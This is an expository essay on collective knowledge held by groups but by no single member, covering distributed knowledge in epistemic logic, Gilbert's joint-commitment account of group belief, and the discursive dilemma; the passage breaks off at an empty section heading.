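# Collective knowledge that no individual member of a group possesses

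## What it means to say that a group knows something

The members of a group can have enough information between them to work out a fact that none of them knows. Suppose one museum guard knows a theft happened on Tuesday, and a second knows Mara was the guard on duty on Tuesdays. Together, these facts imply that Mara was on duty during the theft, but neither guard knows this because they have not told each other what they know. It is not obvious whether the two guards as a pair, or the museum's security staff as a whole, know who was on duty during the theft.

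Cases like this belong to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how people rely on one another in pursuing truth, and with how groups pursue it. People often speak of groups as knowing things. Carter's *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat* gives the examples of asking what the FBI knew before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and what the physics laboratory CERN knows about the Higgs boson. Some of this may be a figure of speech. Kallestrup's *Who Knows?* grants that people also say that flowers know when to blossom, and that they don't mean it literally. It takes talk about groups more seriously because people give groups credit for what they find out and blame them for failing to act on it. The blame can be serious. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know*, the Bush administration's responsibility for invading Iraq depends partly on whether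 it knew, or should have known, that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary speakers will say a group knows how to do something even when its members don't. In a survey that Jenkins and colleagues published in 2014, 116 people considered an organisation like NASA, which builds a space shuttle by giving each part of the job to a specialist who understands only that part. Habgood-Coote calculated the average ratings for this case in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 6.48 that the group knew how to do the job, 3.10 that any member knew, and 1.68 that each member knew. These ratings don't establish whether people are right to say that the group knows, and knowing how to build something may not work like knowing that something is so.

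### Scattered pieces, adopted views and unread results

Discussions of group knowledge often slide between situations that have little in common except that no member knows the truth in question.

Habgood-Coote gives another case of scattered pieces, like that of the guards. A rowing club gives a party and posts one member in each room of the club-house. Every guest visits at least one room and introduces themselves there, but no member meets every guest. Together the members can name everyone who came, but none of them can do it alone. He thinks that the club knows who came even before the members compare lists. An obvious objection is that the club is only in a position to know. It could find out by asking its members, as a person could find out what is in an unread book by reading it.

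Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, tries to answer that objection with a case in which somebody scatters the pieces on purpose. The founder of a lemonade company protects her recipe with a password that has one character per employee. She tells the first employee the first character, and each of the others only a conditional, such as "if the character before yours is this, then yours is that". Nobody knows the last character, but it follows from what all of them know together. Koscholke asks the reader to imagine the employees in a closed room, answering written requests for the password. From outside, their answers would look the same as those of one person who knew it by heart, and he infers that the group knows it too. The test is weaker than it looks, because the employees must pool their pieces inside the room before they can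 answer, and the dispute is about what they knew before they did so. Koscholke doesn't regard his arguments as conclusive.

Samuel Berger, a former US national security adviser, told the commission on the 2001 attacks that "the F.B.I didn't know what it did know". Logicians avoid this paradox with the term distributed knowledge, which means whatever follows from the combined information of a group's members. Two strangers at a bus stop can have distributed knowledge just as two museum guards can. Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, reserves group knowledge for groups with roles, a common purpose and some rules for pursuing it, which would include a museum's security staff but not the strangers.

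A group can also adopt a view that none of its members believes. Carter imagines a committee of three experts who must date a pot. They pool their evidence, follow strict scientific standards and conclude as a committee that the pot dates from about 14,000 BC. But all three are young-earth creationists, and each privately believes that the earth, and so the pot, is less than 6,000 years old. Every member has seen the evidence and can state the conclusion, so the information isn't scattered among them, but none believes the conclusion. In the best-known theory of such cases, Margaret Gilbert's, a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believe it as a body, and none of them can cancel that commitment alone.

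A result can also exist without anyone having seen it. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, discuss a case that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey adapted from Deborah Tollefsen. The 47 members of a United Nations population commission each enter data into a computer separately. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this to the *New York Times* as the commission's finding, although no member is aware of it. Alexander Bird's notion of social knowing, knowledge that a community holds through its institutions and records, allows for such cases.

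The museum can move from one situation to another. If both guards type what they know into a shift log, and the software combines the entries and writes Mara's name in a file that nobody opens, the pieces are no longer scattered. The file now contains the conclusion, though still no person has it in mind. If the guards' committee then reads the file and formally names Mara in its report, the museum has an adopted view, even though every member privately thinks the log must be wrong.

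### Knowledge, testimony and defeaters

Faulkner (2022), in *Collective and extended knowledge*, says that the most common assumption in epistemology is that knowledge is a kind of belief, one that is true and justified. A guard who drew Mara's name from a hat might have a true belief that she was on duty, but he would not know it, because his belief would not be justified. Some philosophers think a belief is justified if the believer has good reasons for it, while others, called process reliabilists, think it is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Many philosophers want a further condition to exclude subtler kinds of luck, but that condition makes little difference to the disputes about groups.

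Belief is the part of knowledge that is difficult to attribute to groups. It is true that Mara was on duty, and the guards' two pieces of knowledge strongly support it, but nobody believes it. The pot committee affirms something that its members disbelieve, and a computer file does not seem to believe anything. Some philosophers therefore drop the belief requirement for groups. Kallestrup mentions Raul Hakli, K. Brad Wray and Kay Mathiesen, who propose that group knowledge, unlike individual knowledge, requires only acceptance, a policy of treating something as true, rather than belief.

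Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* defines testimony as the act in which a speaker or writer reports something to an audience, and a testimony-based belief as one that the audience acquires by accepting the report on the speaker's authority. Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles the audience to accept the report. David Hume thought that hearers need independent reasons to consider the speaker trustworthy, while Thomas Reid thought that they may believe what they hear unless they have reasons for doubt. Testimony matters for groups because members pool what they know by telling one another things, and outsiders usually learn what a group has found from a report.

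Knowledge can also be lost without being forgotten. A defeater is a belief or piece of evidence that removes the justification for another belief. Carter distinguishes *rebutting* defeaters, which count against the truth of a belief, from *undercutting* ones, which indicate that the belief was formed or is maintained in an unreliable way. The guard who places the theft on Tuesday has a rebutting defeater if a trustworthy colleague tells him it happened on Wednesday, and an undercutting one if he learns that the calendar he consulted was out of date. Carter also distinguishes *psychological* defeaters, which a person believes, from *normative* ones, which the person ought to believe given the evidence. A defeater can itself be defeated, as when the colleague turns out to have misread the police report, and the original belief may then be justified again.

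Any account of group knowledge has to explain how contrary evidence can make a group lose knowledge, and a group and its members need not lose it together. Kallestrup describes a criminal trial for careless driving in which police reports, camera footage and eyewitnesses establish the defendant's guilt. Every juror has also heard, from a normally reliable source that is wrong this time, that the defendant was at home. The judge tells the jury to ignore this as hearsay. In Kallestrup's view, the jury then knows that the defendant is guilty but no juror does, because the rumour undermines each juror's own belief while the court's rules keep it from counting against the verdict. Lackey objects that the rule against hearsay is a legal one. Courts have good reason to exclude what an absent source said, since the other side cannot cross-examine the source, but that does not make the evidence any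 weaker. Kallestrup replies that a court can form views only under its rules. That seems enough to show that the jury did its job properly, but it is less clear that doing so gives the jury knowledge when every juror has reason to doubt the verdict.

### Members' minds

On a summative account, a group knows or believes something only if all, most or some of its members do. Anthony Quinton gave the classic version in 1975, writing that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most industrial workers are. Counting how many members know something gives odd results for organisations, though. In an example from *Knowledge-Qua in Groups* (Kallestrup, 2025), a university can know that it faces a deficit when only its senior managers have seen the accounts. Newer versions therefore count only operative members, those whose role gives them authority over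 what the group believes or does.

On a non-summative account, a group can know or believe something that none of its members knows or believes. Habgood-Coote distinguishes summative from non-summative accounts by whether they require at least one member to know what the group knows. The groups of guards, rowers and pot experts don't meet even that requirement, so a summative philosopher must say that they lack the knowledge and that people who credit them with it are speaking loosely. Summative accounts still have defenders. *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief* argues that there are several kinds of group belief and that summative accounts fit them best.

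Non-summative accounts need not involve anything like a group mind. Habgood-Coote points out that someone could say the guards jointly know who was on duty, and that this consists only in each guard knowing his own piece of the answer. Such a person denies only that some guard must know the whole answer.

A separate issue is whether group knowledge supervenes on members' minds, which means that what a group knows cannot differ unless something in its members' minds differs. Hiller and Randall deny that it does. They imagine a Pi Society of 1,000 people, each of whom memorises a different run of 1,000 digits, so that together they have the first million digits of pi. A sheet of paper lists the members in the right order. They argue that if the sheet burns while nobody is looking, the society immediately loses its knowledge, although no member's mind has changed. Kallestrup agrees that members'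 mental states alone do not determine what a group knows, but the only other factors he allows are the members' reasoning and their working relations to one another. He excludes books, websites and other records unless they form part of someone's own thinking.

Carter separates two claims that a non-summative philosopher might make:

- The moderate claim is that a group can know something even when not a single member *knows* it.
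- The radical claim is that a group can know something even when not a single member is *aware* of it.

In one common sense, being aware of a fact means knowing it, which would make the moderate and radical claims the same. Carter instead reads "not aware" as "completely oblivious". The case of the pot committee supports only the moderate claim, because its members are aware of the dating that they reject. The case of the population commission supports the radical claim, if the commission knows anything about the birth rate. The guards are harder to place because the answer depends on whether they have wondered if Mara was on duty during the theft. If each has, they illustrate the moderate claim. If neither has ever considered it, they strictly meet the definition of the radical claim, yet everything that the pair could be said to know would still depend on what is in their individual minds.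 The radical claim and the denial of supervenience are therefore different commitments, as Carter also notes, although the philosophers who accept one often accept the other.

### Who knows, and whom to trust

These cases raise the question of who, if anyone, knows a truth that a group has and its members lack. The answer may be the group, or it may be nobody, because the members are merely in a position to find out. Faulkner defends a less familiar answer, that there can be collective knowledge without a collective knower. He compares such knowledge to Karl Popper's objective knowledge, and holds that individuals come to possess it by standing in the right relation to it. Habgood-Coote reports that Melinda Fagan distinguishes three things called collective knowledge: knowledge that people produce together, knowledge that a collective agent has, and knowledge with a collective content. The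 first does not require the second, since people can produce a result together without there being a group that knows it.

The other question is whether any of this affects how far an outsider should trust the result. Suppose the museum's director opens the forgotten file and reads Mara's name. *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge* describes a corresponding disagreement about individual speakers. Lackey has argued that the reliability of a speaker's testimony explains the hearer's knowledge, whether or not the speaker knows. If that is right, and if it applies to files too, the director needs only a reliable log and reliable software. Other philosophers think the speaker's knowledge does matter. On their view, the director has to find a knower somewhere behind the file or else treat it as another kind of evidence, like a reading on a gauge. In practice, a guard who knew that Mara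 was on duty could also answer questions about it and would retract the claim on learning that the roster had changed, while the file would still give her name.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an unusual test case for these accounts. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this idealised process in 2016. In it, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The copies form a tree, and the one at the root gives the final answer, though there may be no copy that has seen all the reasoning behind it.

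## Distributed knowledge in logic, from 1984 to 2025

Logicians have an exact way to describe groups like the two museum guards, whose members hold different pieces of a truth. Computer scientists did most to develop it. In the early 1980s, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses were studying networks of computers in which each machine can act only on its own memory and the messages it has received. Engineers who design such networks often reason about what a machine "knows". They might argue that a sender can discard a packet of data after receiving an acknowledgement, because it then knows the packet has arrived. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) turned this informal reasoning into a logic and extended it from single machines to groups. They presented an earlier version in 1984.

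*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) reports that Friedrich Hayek discussed the idea of pooled knowledge informally in 1945 and Risto Hilpinen more formally in 1977. Halpern and Moses later rediscovered it and made it popular. They first named it "implicit knowledge", but changed the name because other researchers were using that phrase for something else.

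Halpern and Moses ranked several ways in which a group might know a fact. From the strongest to the weakest, the main ones are:

- *Common knowledge*: everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.
- Everyone in the group knows it.
- Someone in the group knows it.
- *Distributed knowledge*: a person who knew everything that each member knows would know it.

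Each of these implies the next, and even distributed knowledge implies that the fact is true. If all the machines work from one shared memory, the levels coincide, because every machine has the same information. In a network of separate memories the levels are distinct, and much of the communication serves to move facts to a higher level. Suppose every machine is waiting for another one to finish, so that none can proceed. This deadlock is distributed knowledge in the network from the start, and a detection program makes it known to at least one machine.

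### Possible worlds

The logic uses an idea the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed in 1962. An agent's information rules out some possibilities and leaves others open. Logicians call these possibilities *worlds*, although each need only specify the facts that matter to the problem. An agent cannot tell two worlds apart if it would have the same information in both. It knows a statement if the statement is true in every world it cannot tell apart from the actual one.

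In the museum, let p be the statement that the theft happened on a Tuesday, and q the statement that Mara was on duty during the theft. This gives four worlds, and in the actual one both statements are true. Guard A has seen the roster and knows that if p is true, so is q. Guard B knows p.

| World | p (Tuesday) | q (Mara on duty) | Open for A? | Open for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | true | true | yes | yes |
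| w2 | true | false | no | yes |
| w3 | false | true | yes | no |
| w4 | false | false | yes | no |

A's open worlds are w1, w3 and w4. A doesn't know q, because q is false in w4. B's open worlds are w1 and w2, and B doesn't know q either, because q is false in w2. The only world open to both is w1, where q is true, so the guards have distributed knowledge that Mara was on duty.

In general, a group G has distributed knowledge of a statement φ at a world s if φ is true in every world that no member of G can tell apart from s. In symbols, where s ∼ₐ t means that agent a cannot tell s apart from t:

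A group G has distributed knowledge of φ at a world s, written D_G φ, if and only if φ is true at every world t that no member of G can distinguish from s (that is, s ∼ₐ t for all a in G).

This is the *intersection definition*, since the relevant worlds are those in the intersection of the members' sets. For a group of one, it is the same as the definition of individual knowledge. Adding a member can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it, and adding one with exactly the same information as an existing member leaves it unchanged.

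Pooling a group's knowledge does not always settle a question. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Alice's daughter and Betty's daughter are each at either the playground or the library. Each girl has promised to call her mother if she is at the playground without the other, and neither has called. Alice can infer that if her daughter is at the playground, Betty's is too, and Betty can infer the reverse. By combining what they know, the mothers can work out that the girls are in the same place, but not which place.

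*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the standard textbook, describes distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows. No such person has to exist. By definition he would know q, but that is not the same as somebody, or the group, knowing it.

### Information that members cannot put into words

Thinking of pooling as a conversation leads to a rival definition. In the mid-1990s van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, gave the example of three computer scientists working on a theorem. One has proved a lemma, another has proved a second lemma, and the third has proved that the two lemmas together imply the theorem. If they told one another their results, they could conclude that the theorem is true. The paper showed that group knowledge under the intersection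 definition does not always work like this, because a group can know something that does not follow from what its members know.

On the *full communication definition*, a group has distributed knowledge of φ only if φ follows logically from the sentences its members know. These sentences must belong to a fixed language, normally one with some basic statements, words such as "not" and "or", and the phrase "agent a knows that". The language can't include "it is distributed knowledge that". If it did, the members could in some cases establish φ only by telling one another that φ was distributed knowledge, and the definition would be circular.

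Anything that is distributed knowledge on the full communication definition is also distributed knowledge on the intersection definition. The converse fails because members can have information that their language cannot express. Suppose A knows that a certain card is red, and B knows that a coin landed heads if and only if the card is red. Only one world is consistent with both what A knows and what B knows, and in that world the coin landed heads. On the intersection definition, they therefore have distributed knowledge that it landed heads.

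Now suppose that their language has words for the coin and for what each of them knows, but none for the card. A cannot report the card's colour, and B cannot report how the coin depends on it. Neither knows how the coin landed. They can tell each other this, but it is true in all four worlds of the example, so it rules nothing out. On the full communication definition, they therefore have no distributed knowledge that the coin landed heads. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer 2024) gives a six-world example that works the same way.

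Real people would invent a word for the card or point at it. Galimullin and Kuijer also mention merging databases and a Vulcan mind-meld. The intersection definition depends only on what information members have, not on how they might share it. Even when the words exist, talking can be a poor way to share everything. In *Learning What Others Know*, Baltag and Smets (2021) point out that stating all that an agent knows may take a huge formula, and that the order of announcements can matter because one announcement can make other information impossible to express. They therefore model the act of sharing everything directly, as when someone gives a colleague access to a database.

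The two definitions agree in many ordinary cases. For example, the guards have distributed knowledge of q on both definitions, because they can state what they know and q follows from it. Van der Hoek and colleagues also identified two conditions on models that together guarantee that group knowledge follows from what the members know.

### What members would learn by talking

*Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) shows that, for some statements, distributed knowledge differs from what members could come to know by talking to one another, even if they can express everything. Informal descriptions often treat the two as the same.

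The sentence "p is true and A does not know it" is true in the museum, because the theft happened on a Tuesday and only B knows that. The actual world is the only one that both guards consider possible, so they have distributed knowledge of the sentence. But A can never know it, because A would have to know p, and then the second half would be false. If B tells A that the theft was on a Tuesday, A can work out that the sentence *was* true, but telling A has made it false. Galimullin and Kuijer therefore describe distributed knowledge as backward-looking. It concerns what the members could discover about how things stood before they shared anything.

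Ågotnes and Wáng don't think the standard definition is mistaken, since a third party who learned what both guards know, without telling them, could know the sentence. They propose a separate *resolution operator* for what happens when members share their information. R_G φ means that φ is true after the members of G have told one another everything they know. To evaluate it, one replaces each member's set of open worlds with the intersection of all the members' sets, leaves everyone else's set unchanged, and checks whether φ is true in the new model. In the museum, A's set shrinks from three worlds to w1, so A now knows p, and "p is true and A does not know it" is false. This corresponds to a meeting in a closed room, where outsiders know that the members are sharing information but don't hear what it is.

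They showed that a member will know φ after the sharing if and only if the group already has distributed knowledge that φ will be true after the sharing. Talking doesn't change facts such as which day the theft happened or who was on duty, so for these the informal description is right: distributed knowledge is exactly what the members would know if they shared everything. The description can fail only for statements about what people know, since talking can change those.

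The password in Koscholke's lemonade company is an ordinary fact, so it is distributed knowledge before the employees pool their pieces. Someone can accept all of the logic and still think that, before the pooling, the company was only in a position to find out the password.

### Twelve definitions and the choices that matter

Galimullin and Kuijer compare 12 definitions of "sharing everything" that differ in four ways. Members may share sentences, or they may share information in a way that doesn't depend on sentences. If they use sentences, each member may contribute one or infinitely many, and the members may contribute all at once or in turns. The definition may require that every member learn φ, or only that at least one does.

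Many of the 12 definitions are equivalent, which leaves five distinct ones. The table lists these from hardest to easiest to satisfy, so whatever counts as distributed knowledge in one row also counts in the rows below it.

| How members share information | Who must learn φ | Equivalent definitions |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence each, at once or in turns | One or all, with the same result | 4 |
| Infinitely many sentences, at once or in a simple infinite sequence | All | 2 |
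| Infinitely many sentences, at once or in a simple infinite sequence | At least one | 2 |
| Infinitely many sentences, with further turns after an infinite sequence has ended | One or all, with the same result | 2 |
| Without sentences (the intersection definition) | One or all, with the same result | 2 |

The four definitions in the top row are equivalent to full communication. A member limited to one sentence can still join any finite number of statements with "and". It also doesn't matter whether one member or every member must learn φ. Suppose that only A would learn φ from the exchange. A can add to her own contribution, "and if what the rest of you are saying is true, so is φ". Anyone who hears all the contributions can then conclude φ. Similarly, the members don't need to take turns. Instead of waiting for B to speak, A can state in advance what would follow if B's statement were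 true.

Differences appear when members have infinitely much to report. Suppose A and B each have their own infinite list of coin tosses, and both know that a lamp is on if and only if the lists match at every place. Every toss on both lists came up tails, so the lamp is on. No single sentence of the language can describe a whole list, so it is not distributed knowledge that the lamp is on if each member can share only one sentence, but it is if they can share infinitely many.

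Who must learn φ can matter here too. In another of their examples, B alone knows which of two rules connects the lists to the lamp, and the language can't express either rule. After hearing A's list, B can work out that the lamp is on, but A can't work this out from B's list. A can learn it only if B gets another turn after A has finished the infinite list.

An actual group can exchange only finitely many sentences, so the order of speaking and the number of members who must learn φ make no difference. The only remaining question is whether members can put their information into words. This assumes that they reason perfectly. A's trick works only if she has worked out what would follow from the others' statements before she hears them.

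### Logical omniscience and algorithmic knowledge

Standard logics of knowledge make this assumption. If an agent knows p, then p is true in every world open for the agent, and so is everything that follows from p. The agent therefore knows all the consequences of what it knows, along with every logical truth. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, anyone who knows today's date and day of the week, and the rules of the calendar, also knows what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. By the same reasoning, an intruder who knows a very large number knows its prime factors, but some encryption is useful because intruders can't compute such factors in a reasonable time.

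Distributed knowledge also includes everything that follows from the members' combined information, however hard it is to derive. A mathematical theorem is true in every possible world, so, strangely, each of the three computer scientists should know it before they meet. The example works only if the model treats the lemmas as ordinary facts that could have been false.

Halpern and Moses accepted this consequence because they were ascribing knowledge to machines from the outside. On their definition, a machine can know something without being aware of it or having computed it. This definition is useful for finding the limits of a network. If the machines couldn't complete a task even with all the knowledge their full histories give them, they can't complete it at all.

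An agent that has to act on its knowledge needs to be able to compute it. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) proposes a definition that takes this into account. It divides an agent's state into data and an algorithm, which takes the data and a statement φ as input and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ if and only if the output is "Yes". "No" means that the agent doesn't know φ, not that φ is false, and "?" means that the agent can't compute whether it knows φ.

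The algorithm has to be part of the agent's own state. For any statement, either a program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" will be correct, but this doesn't help an agent that can't tell which one to use. The division between data and algorithm also explains how an expert and a novice can see the same cards in blackjack and know different things, because they apply different algorithms to the same data.

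This definition avoids logical omniscience, because an algorithm can output "Yes" for p and for "if p then q" without doing so for q. But algorithmic knowledge need not be knowledge in the usual sense, since a bad algorithm can output "Yes" for something false. Halpern and colleagues therefore call an algorithm *sound* if its "Yes" and "No" outputs are always correct about what the agent knows in the standard sense, and *complete* if it never outputs "?". If an algorithm is both, algorithmic and standard knowledge coincide. Soundness alone doesn't guarantee much, since an algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound.

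In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare algorithmic knowledge with three other ways to avoid omniscience: listing the sentences an agent knows, requiring the agent to be aware of a statement before it can know it, and allowing "impossible" worlds in which logical truths fail.

Algorithmic knowledge is a property of single agents. To apply it to the guards, one would have to specify an algorithm that takes both guards' data as input, and somebody or something that runs it. Until the guards talk or use the shift log, nobody and nothing runs such an algorithm, so they have distributed knowledge that Mara was on duty but nothing comparable to algorithmic knowledge of it. This seems to me the most important gap between the logic and the everyday idea of group knowledge, because people usually expect a group that knows the answer to be able to give it.

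The intersection definition can also attribute too little knowledge to a group whose members reason imperfectly. *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (Crescenzi, 2024) describes a case with two people, Carol and Bob, and two possible states of the world. For example, suppose Bob would hear an alarm if there were a fire. When it rings, he knows there is a fire. When it is silent, he fails to reflect that he would have known about a fire, so he still considers one possible. Carol can't hear the alarm, but she reasons perfectly. If Bob tells her he doesn't know of any fire, she can infer that there is none and tell him so. But before they talk, neither can rule out a fire, so under the intersection definition they have no distributed knowledge that there isn't one.

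Crescenzi also finds groups in which no single member could draw all the inferences that the others draw, even after hearing everything the others initially knew. Two members then have to exchange their conclusions as well as their starting information, and they can play the part of the wise man only together. Members may also care about different questions. Baltag, Boddy and Smets (2018) take this into account in *Group knowledge in interrogative epistemology* and conclude that what a group can actually come to know typically lies between its common knowledge and its distributed knowledge.

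### Information that nobody combines

All these definitions concern what the members' information implies or what they could learn by sharing it, and none requires them to share it. The guards have distributed knowledge of who was on duty even if they never meet and cannot act on the answer. Their distributed knowledge is the same before and after the software combines their shift log entries. Finding out whether real groups share their information requires experiments.

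The concept is also little help with the pot committee, whose members have already pooled their evidence. Saying that the guards have distributed knowledge means only that their separate pieces of information together rule out every world in which Mara was not on duty, even if nobody ever puts the two pieces together.

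## Gilbert's account of group belief from 1987 and its critics

Margaret Gilbert's theory of group belief fits groups like the pot committee, which adopted a conclusion that each member privately rejects. She proposed it in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) to replace the summative account, which she thought did not match what people ordinarily mean when they say a group believes something.

### Counting believers

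The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* distinguishes two summative accounts that Gilbert discussed in 1987. In the simple account, whether a group believes something depends only on how many of its members believe it. The complex account also requires the members to know of one another's beliefs.

Gilbert argues that shared belief isn't enough for group belief. *Group Belief* (Shokri, 2025) illustrates this with ten friends planning a camping trip. Each privately thinks Banff is the best place to go, but none knows that the others agree. If someone asked one of them where the group wanted to camp, the natural answer would be that they hadn't decided. The complex account can deal with this case, because the friends don't know one another's opinions.

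It has more trouble with two groups that have the same members. Shokri imagines a panel of experts who serve as both the modern art jury and the classical art jury in a competition, and who think a work deserves a prize in one section but not in the other. That could just mean the experts have different beliefs about two questions. Gilbert's point is clearer if one jury has discussed the work and reached a view while the other has yet to meet. Only the first jury then has a view, even though both have the same members with the same beliefs.

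She also argues that a group can believe something that none of its members believes. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* (2014), describe Joe, who says "Lovely day!" to Karen because he wants to say something pleasant. Karen agrees because she wants to be agreeable. They then meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him that "we" think it's a lovely day. Gilbert and Pilchman think what Karen tells Fred is true, whatever she and Joe privately think of the weather.

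Townsend (2015) quotes another of Gilbert's examples in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*. Roz thinks that no country is ever justified in taking up arms against another. When Mark says forcefully that defensive wars are justifiable, she replies "Yes, indeed" to avoid an argument. Mark may not have meant what he said either. In Gilbert's view, either of them could now properly say that they believe, as a pair, that a defensive war is justifiable.

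Some people will hear these remarks differently than Gilbert does. If Fred found out that neither Karen nor Joe liked the weather, he might feel that Karen had misled him. Townsend notes that the two sides differ in method. Gilbert takes such remarks to be true and thinks a theory has to explain why, while her critics tend to think that a theory of belief should decide whether they are true.

### Joint commitment

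On Gilbert's account, the members of a population collectively believe p if and only if they are jointly committed to believe p as a body. To believe p as a body is to act together, as far as possible, like a single person who believes p. She called this "joint acceptance" in 1987, and some of her critics still use that term.

Gilbert and Pilchman start from personal commitments. If Jake decides to go to the store, he has committed himself to going, and other things being equal he ought to go. He made this commitment alone, so he can cancel it alone by changing his mind. A joint commitment arises when each of several people openly expresses readiness to commit them all. The others must know about this readiness, and in Gilbert's full account it has to be common knowledge, the strongest level in Halpern and Moses's ranking. A murmur of "yes, indeed" is usually enough to meet these conditions.

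Because the parties created the commitment together, they can normally cancel it only together. One of the pot experts can't free herself just by changing her mind. She also owes it to the others to speak in line with the committee's view when she speaks as a member. If she told a journalist, on the committee's behalf, that the pot was 5,000 years old, the other two could rebuke her, even though they privately agree with her. She could avoid this by saying "Personally, I doubt the committee's date". *Remarks on collective belief* (Gilbert 1994) uses the offence that people take at such lapses as a main piece of evidence for the theory. Summative accounts don't explain this offence, because if most people in a street think that it will rain, that gives none of them a right to complain when a neighbour says it won't.

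Some group beliefs constrain what members do as well as what they say. A collective belief that smoking is bad creates a commitment that bears on whether members smoke, while a collective belief in the big bang has little effect on what they do. Shokri sees this as a sign that Gilbert has described a group decision. In his example, ten friends all believe that jeans are cool and say so as a group, but none of them deserves a rebuke for wearing a dress the next day unless they had agreed not to.

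Many organisations also let a few people decide what the organisation thinks. In *Group belief reconceived*, de Ridder (2022) adopts Raimo Tuomela's solution, in which only the operative members need to be jointly committed and the others tacitly accept the resulting view, or at least ought to. Gilbert and Pilchman instead describe special background commitments, in which members commit in advance to believe as a body whatever their leader says in a certain context.

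### What group knowledge adds

Gilbert's *Collective Epistemology* (2004) treats joint commitment as necessary and sufficient for group belief. But a joint commitment doesn't make the belief true or justified, and knowledge is usually thought to require both. So the pot committee knows the date only if the pot is about 16,000 years old and the committee is justified in thinking so.

Frederick Schmitt and Raul Hakli extend Gilbert's idea to justification. According to Schwengerer's *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification*, they hold that a group's belief is justified when its members jointly accept a reason for it. On this view, a group can have justification that its members lack. The view would fit the case of Kallestrup's jury, which sets aside a rumour that every juror has heard.

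Jennifer Lackey objects that if only jointly accepted reasons count, groups could choose their evidence. In a case she gives in The Philosophers' Magazine, every member of the tobacco company Philip Morris knows the scientific evidence that smoking causes disease. Each also thinks the dangers give the company a reason to believe cigarette boxes should carry warnings. But because of the money and legal liability at stake, none would accept this reason on the company's behalf. On this view, the company doesn't have the reason, and its belief that the boxes need no warnings could be justified. It seems wrong that a company could improve its justification by agreeing to ignore what all its members know.

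A process reliabilist would instead ask how likely the group's way of forming views is to produce true ones. One can calculate this for some voting procedures.

### A conclusion that every voter rejects

Philip Pettit, often working with Christian List, has studied groups that form their views by voting. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells one of his cases, in which three employees must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety measure at work. Each will support doing so only if she thinks the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

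| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three employees rejects a different premise, so they unanimously reject the sacrifice if they vote on it directly. If they vote on each premise instead and adopt the conclusion that follows, they approve the sacrifice, although none of them favours it. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), points out that the ideal of deliberative democracy does not settle which procedure a group should use.

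The opposite conflict can also arise. In a case from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), three judges must order a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

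List (2005) distinguishes two challenges for such procedures: keeping the group's judgements consistent and making them track the truth. In the employees' case, voting on the premises keeps the judgements consistent, and under some assumptions it also tracks the truth well. Suppose that all three premises are factual and independent, and that each has a prior probability of 1/2. Each employee is right about each premise with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent.

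If a premise is true, the probability that two particular employees accept it and the third rejects it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If it is false, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The votes are nine times as likely if the premise is true, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that all three premises are true is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. From her own judgements alone, Employee A should put that probability at only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08, because she accepts two of the premises and rejects the third.

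Collecting only the final verdicts would discard most of this information. On the same assumptions, someone told only that all three employees rejected the conjunction should give it a probability of about 0.003.

So the votes can support a conclusion that each voter has good reason to reject on her own. A probability of 0.73 is too low for knowledge on most views, since the group would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. On these assumptions, the conclusion would be almost certain if thirty employees split in the same proportions. But if a third of them were wrong about each premise, that would be a reason to doubt that they are right nine times out of ten.

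The disagreement should also disappear once the employees see the votes. Each employee then has the same evidence as the group, and if she trusts her colleagues as much as herself, she should raise her estimate to 0.73.

Distributed knowledge can't describe this case, because what members know can't conflict, and these employees disagree about every premise. Gilbert's account can describe it if the employees agreed beforehand to stand by whatever the votes on the premises implied. They are then jointly committed to the conclusion, which is the group's belief even though all three reject it.

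### Belief or acceptance

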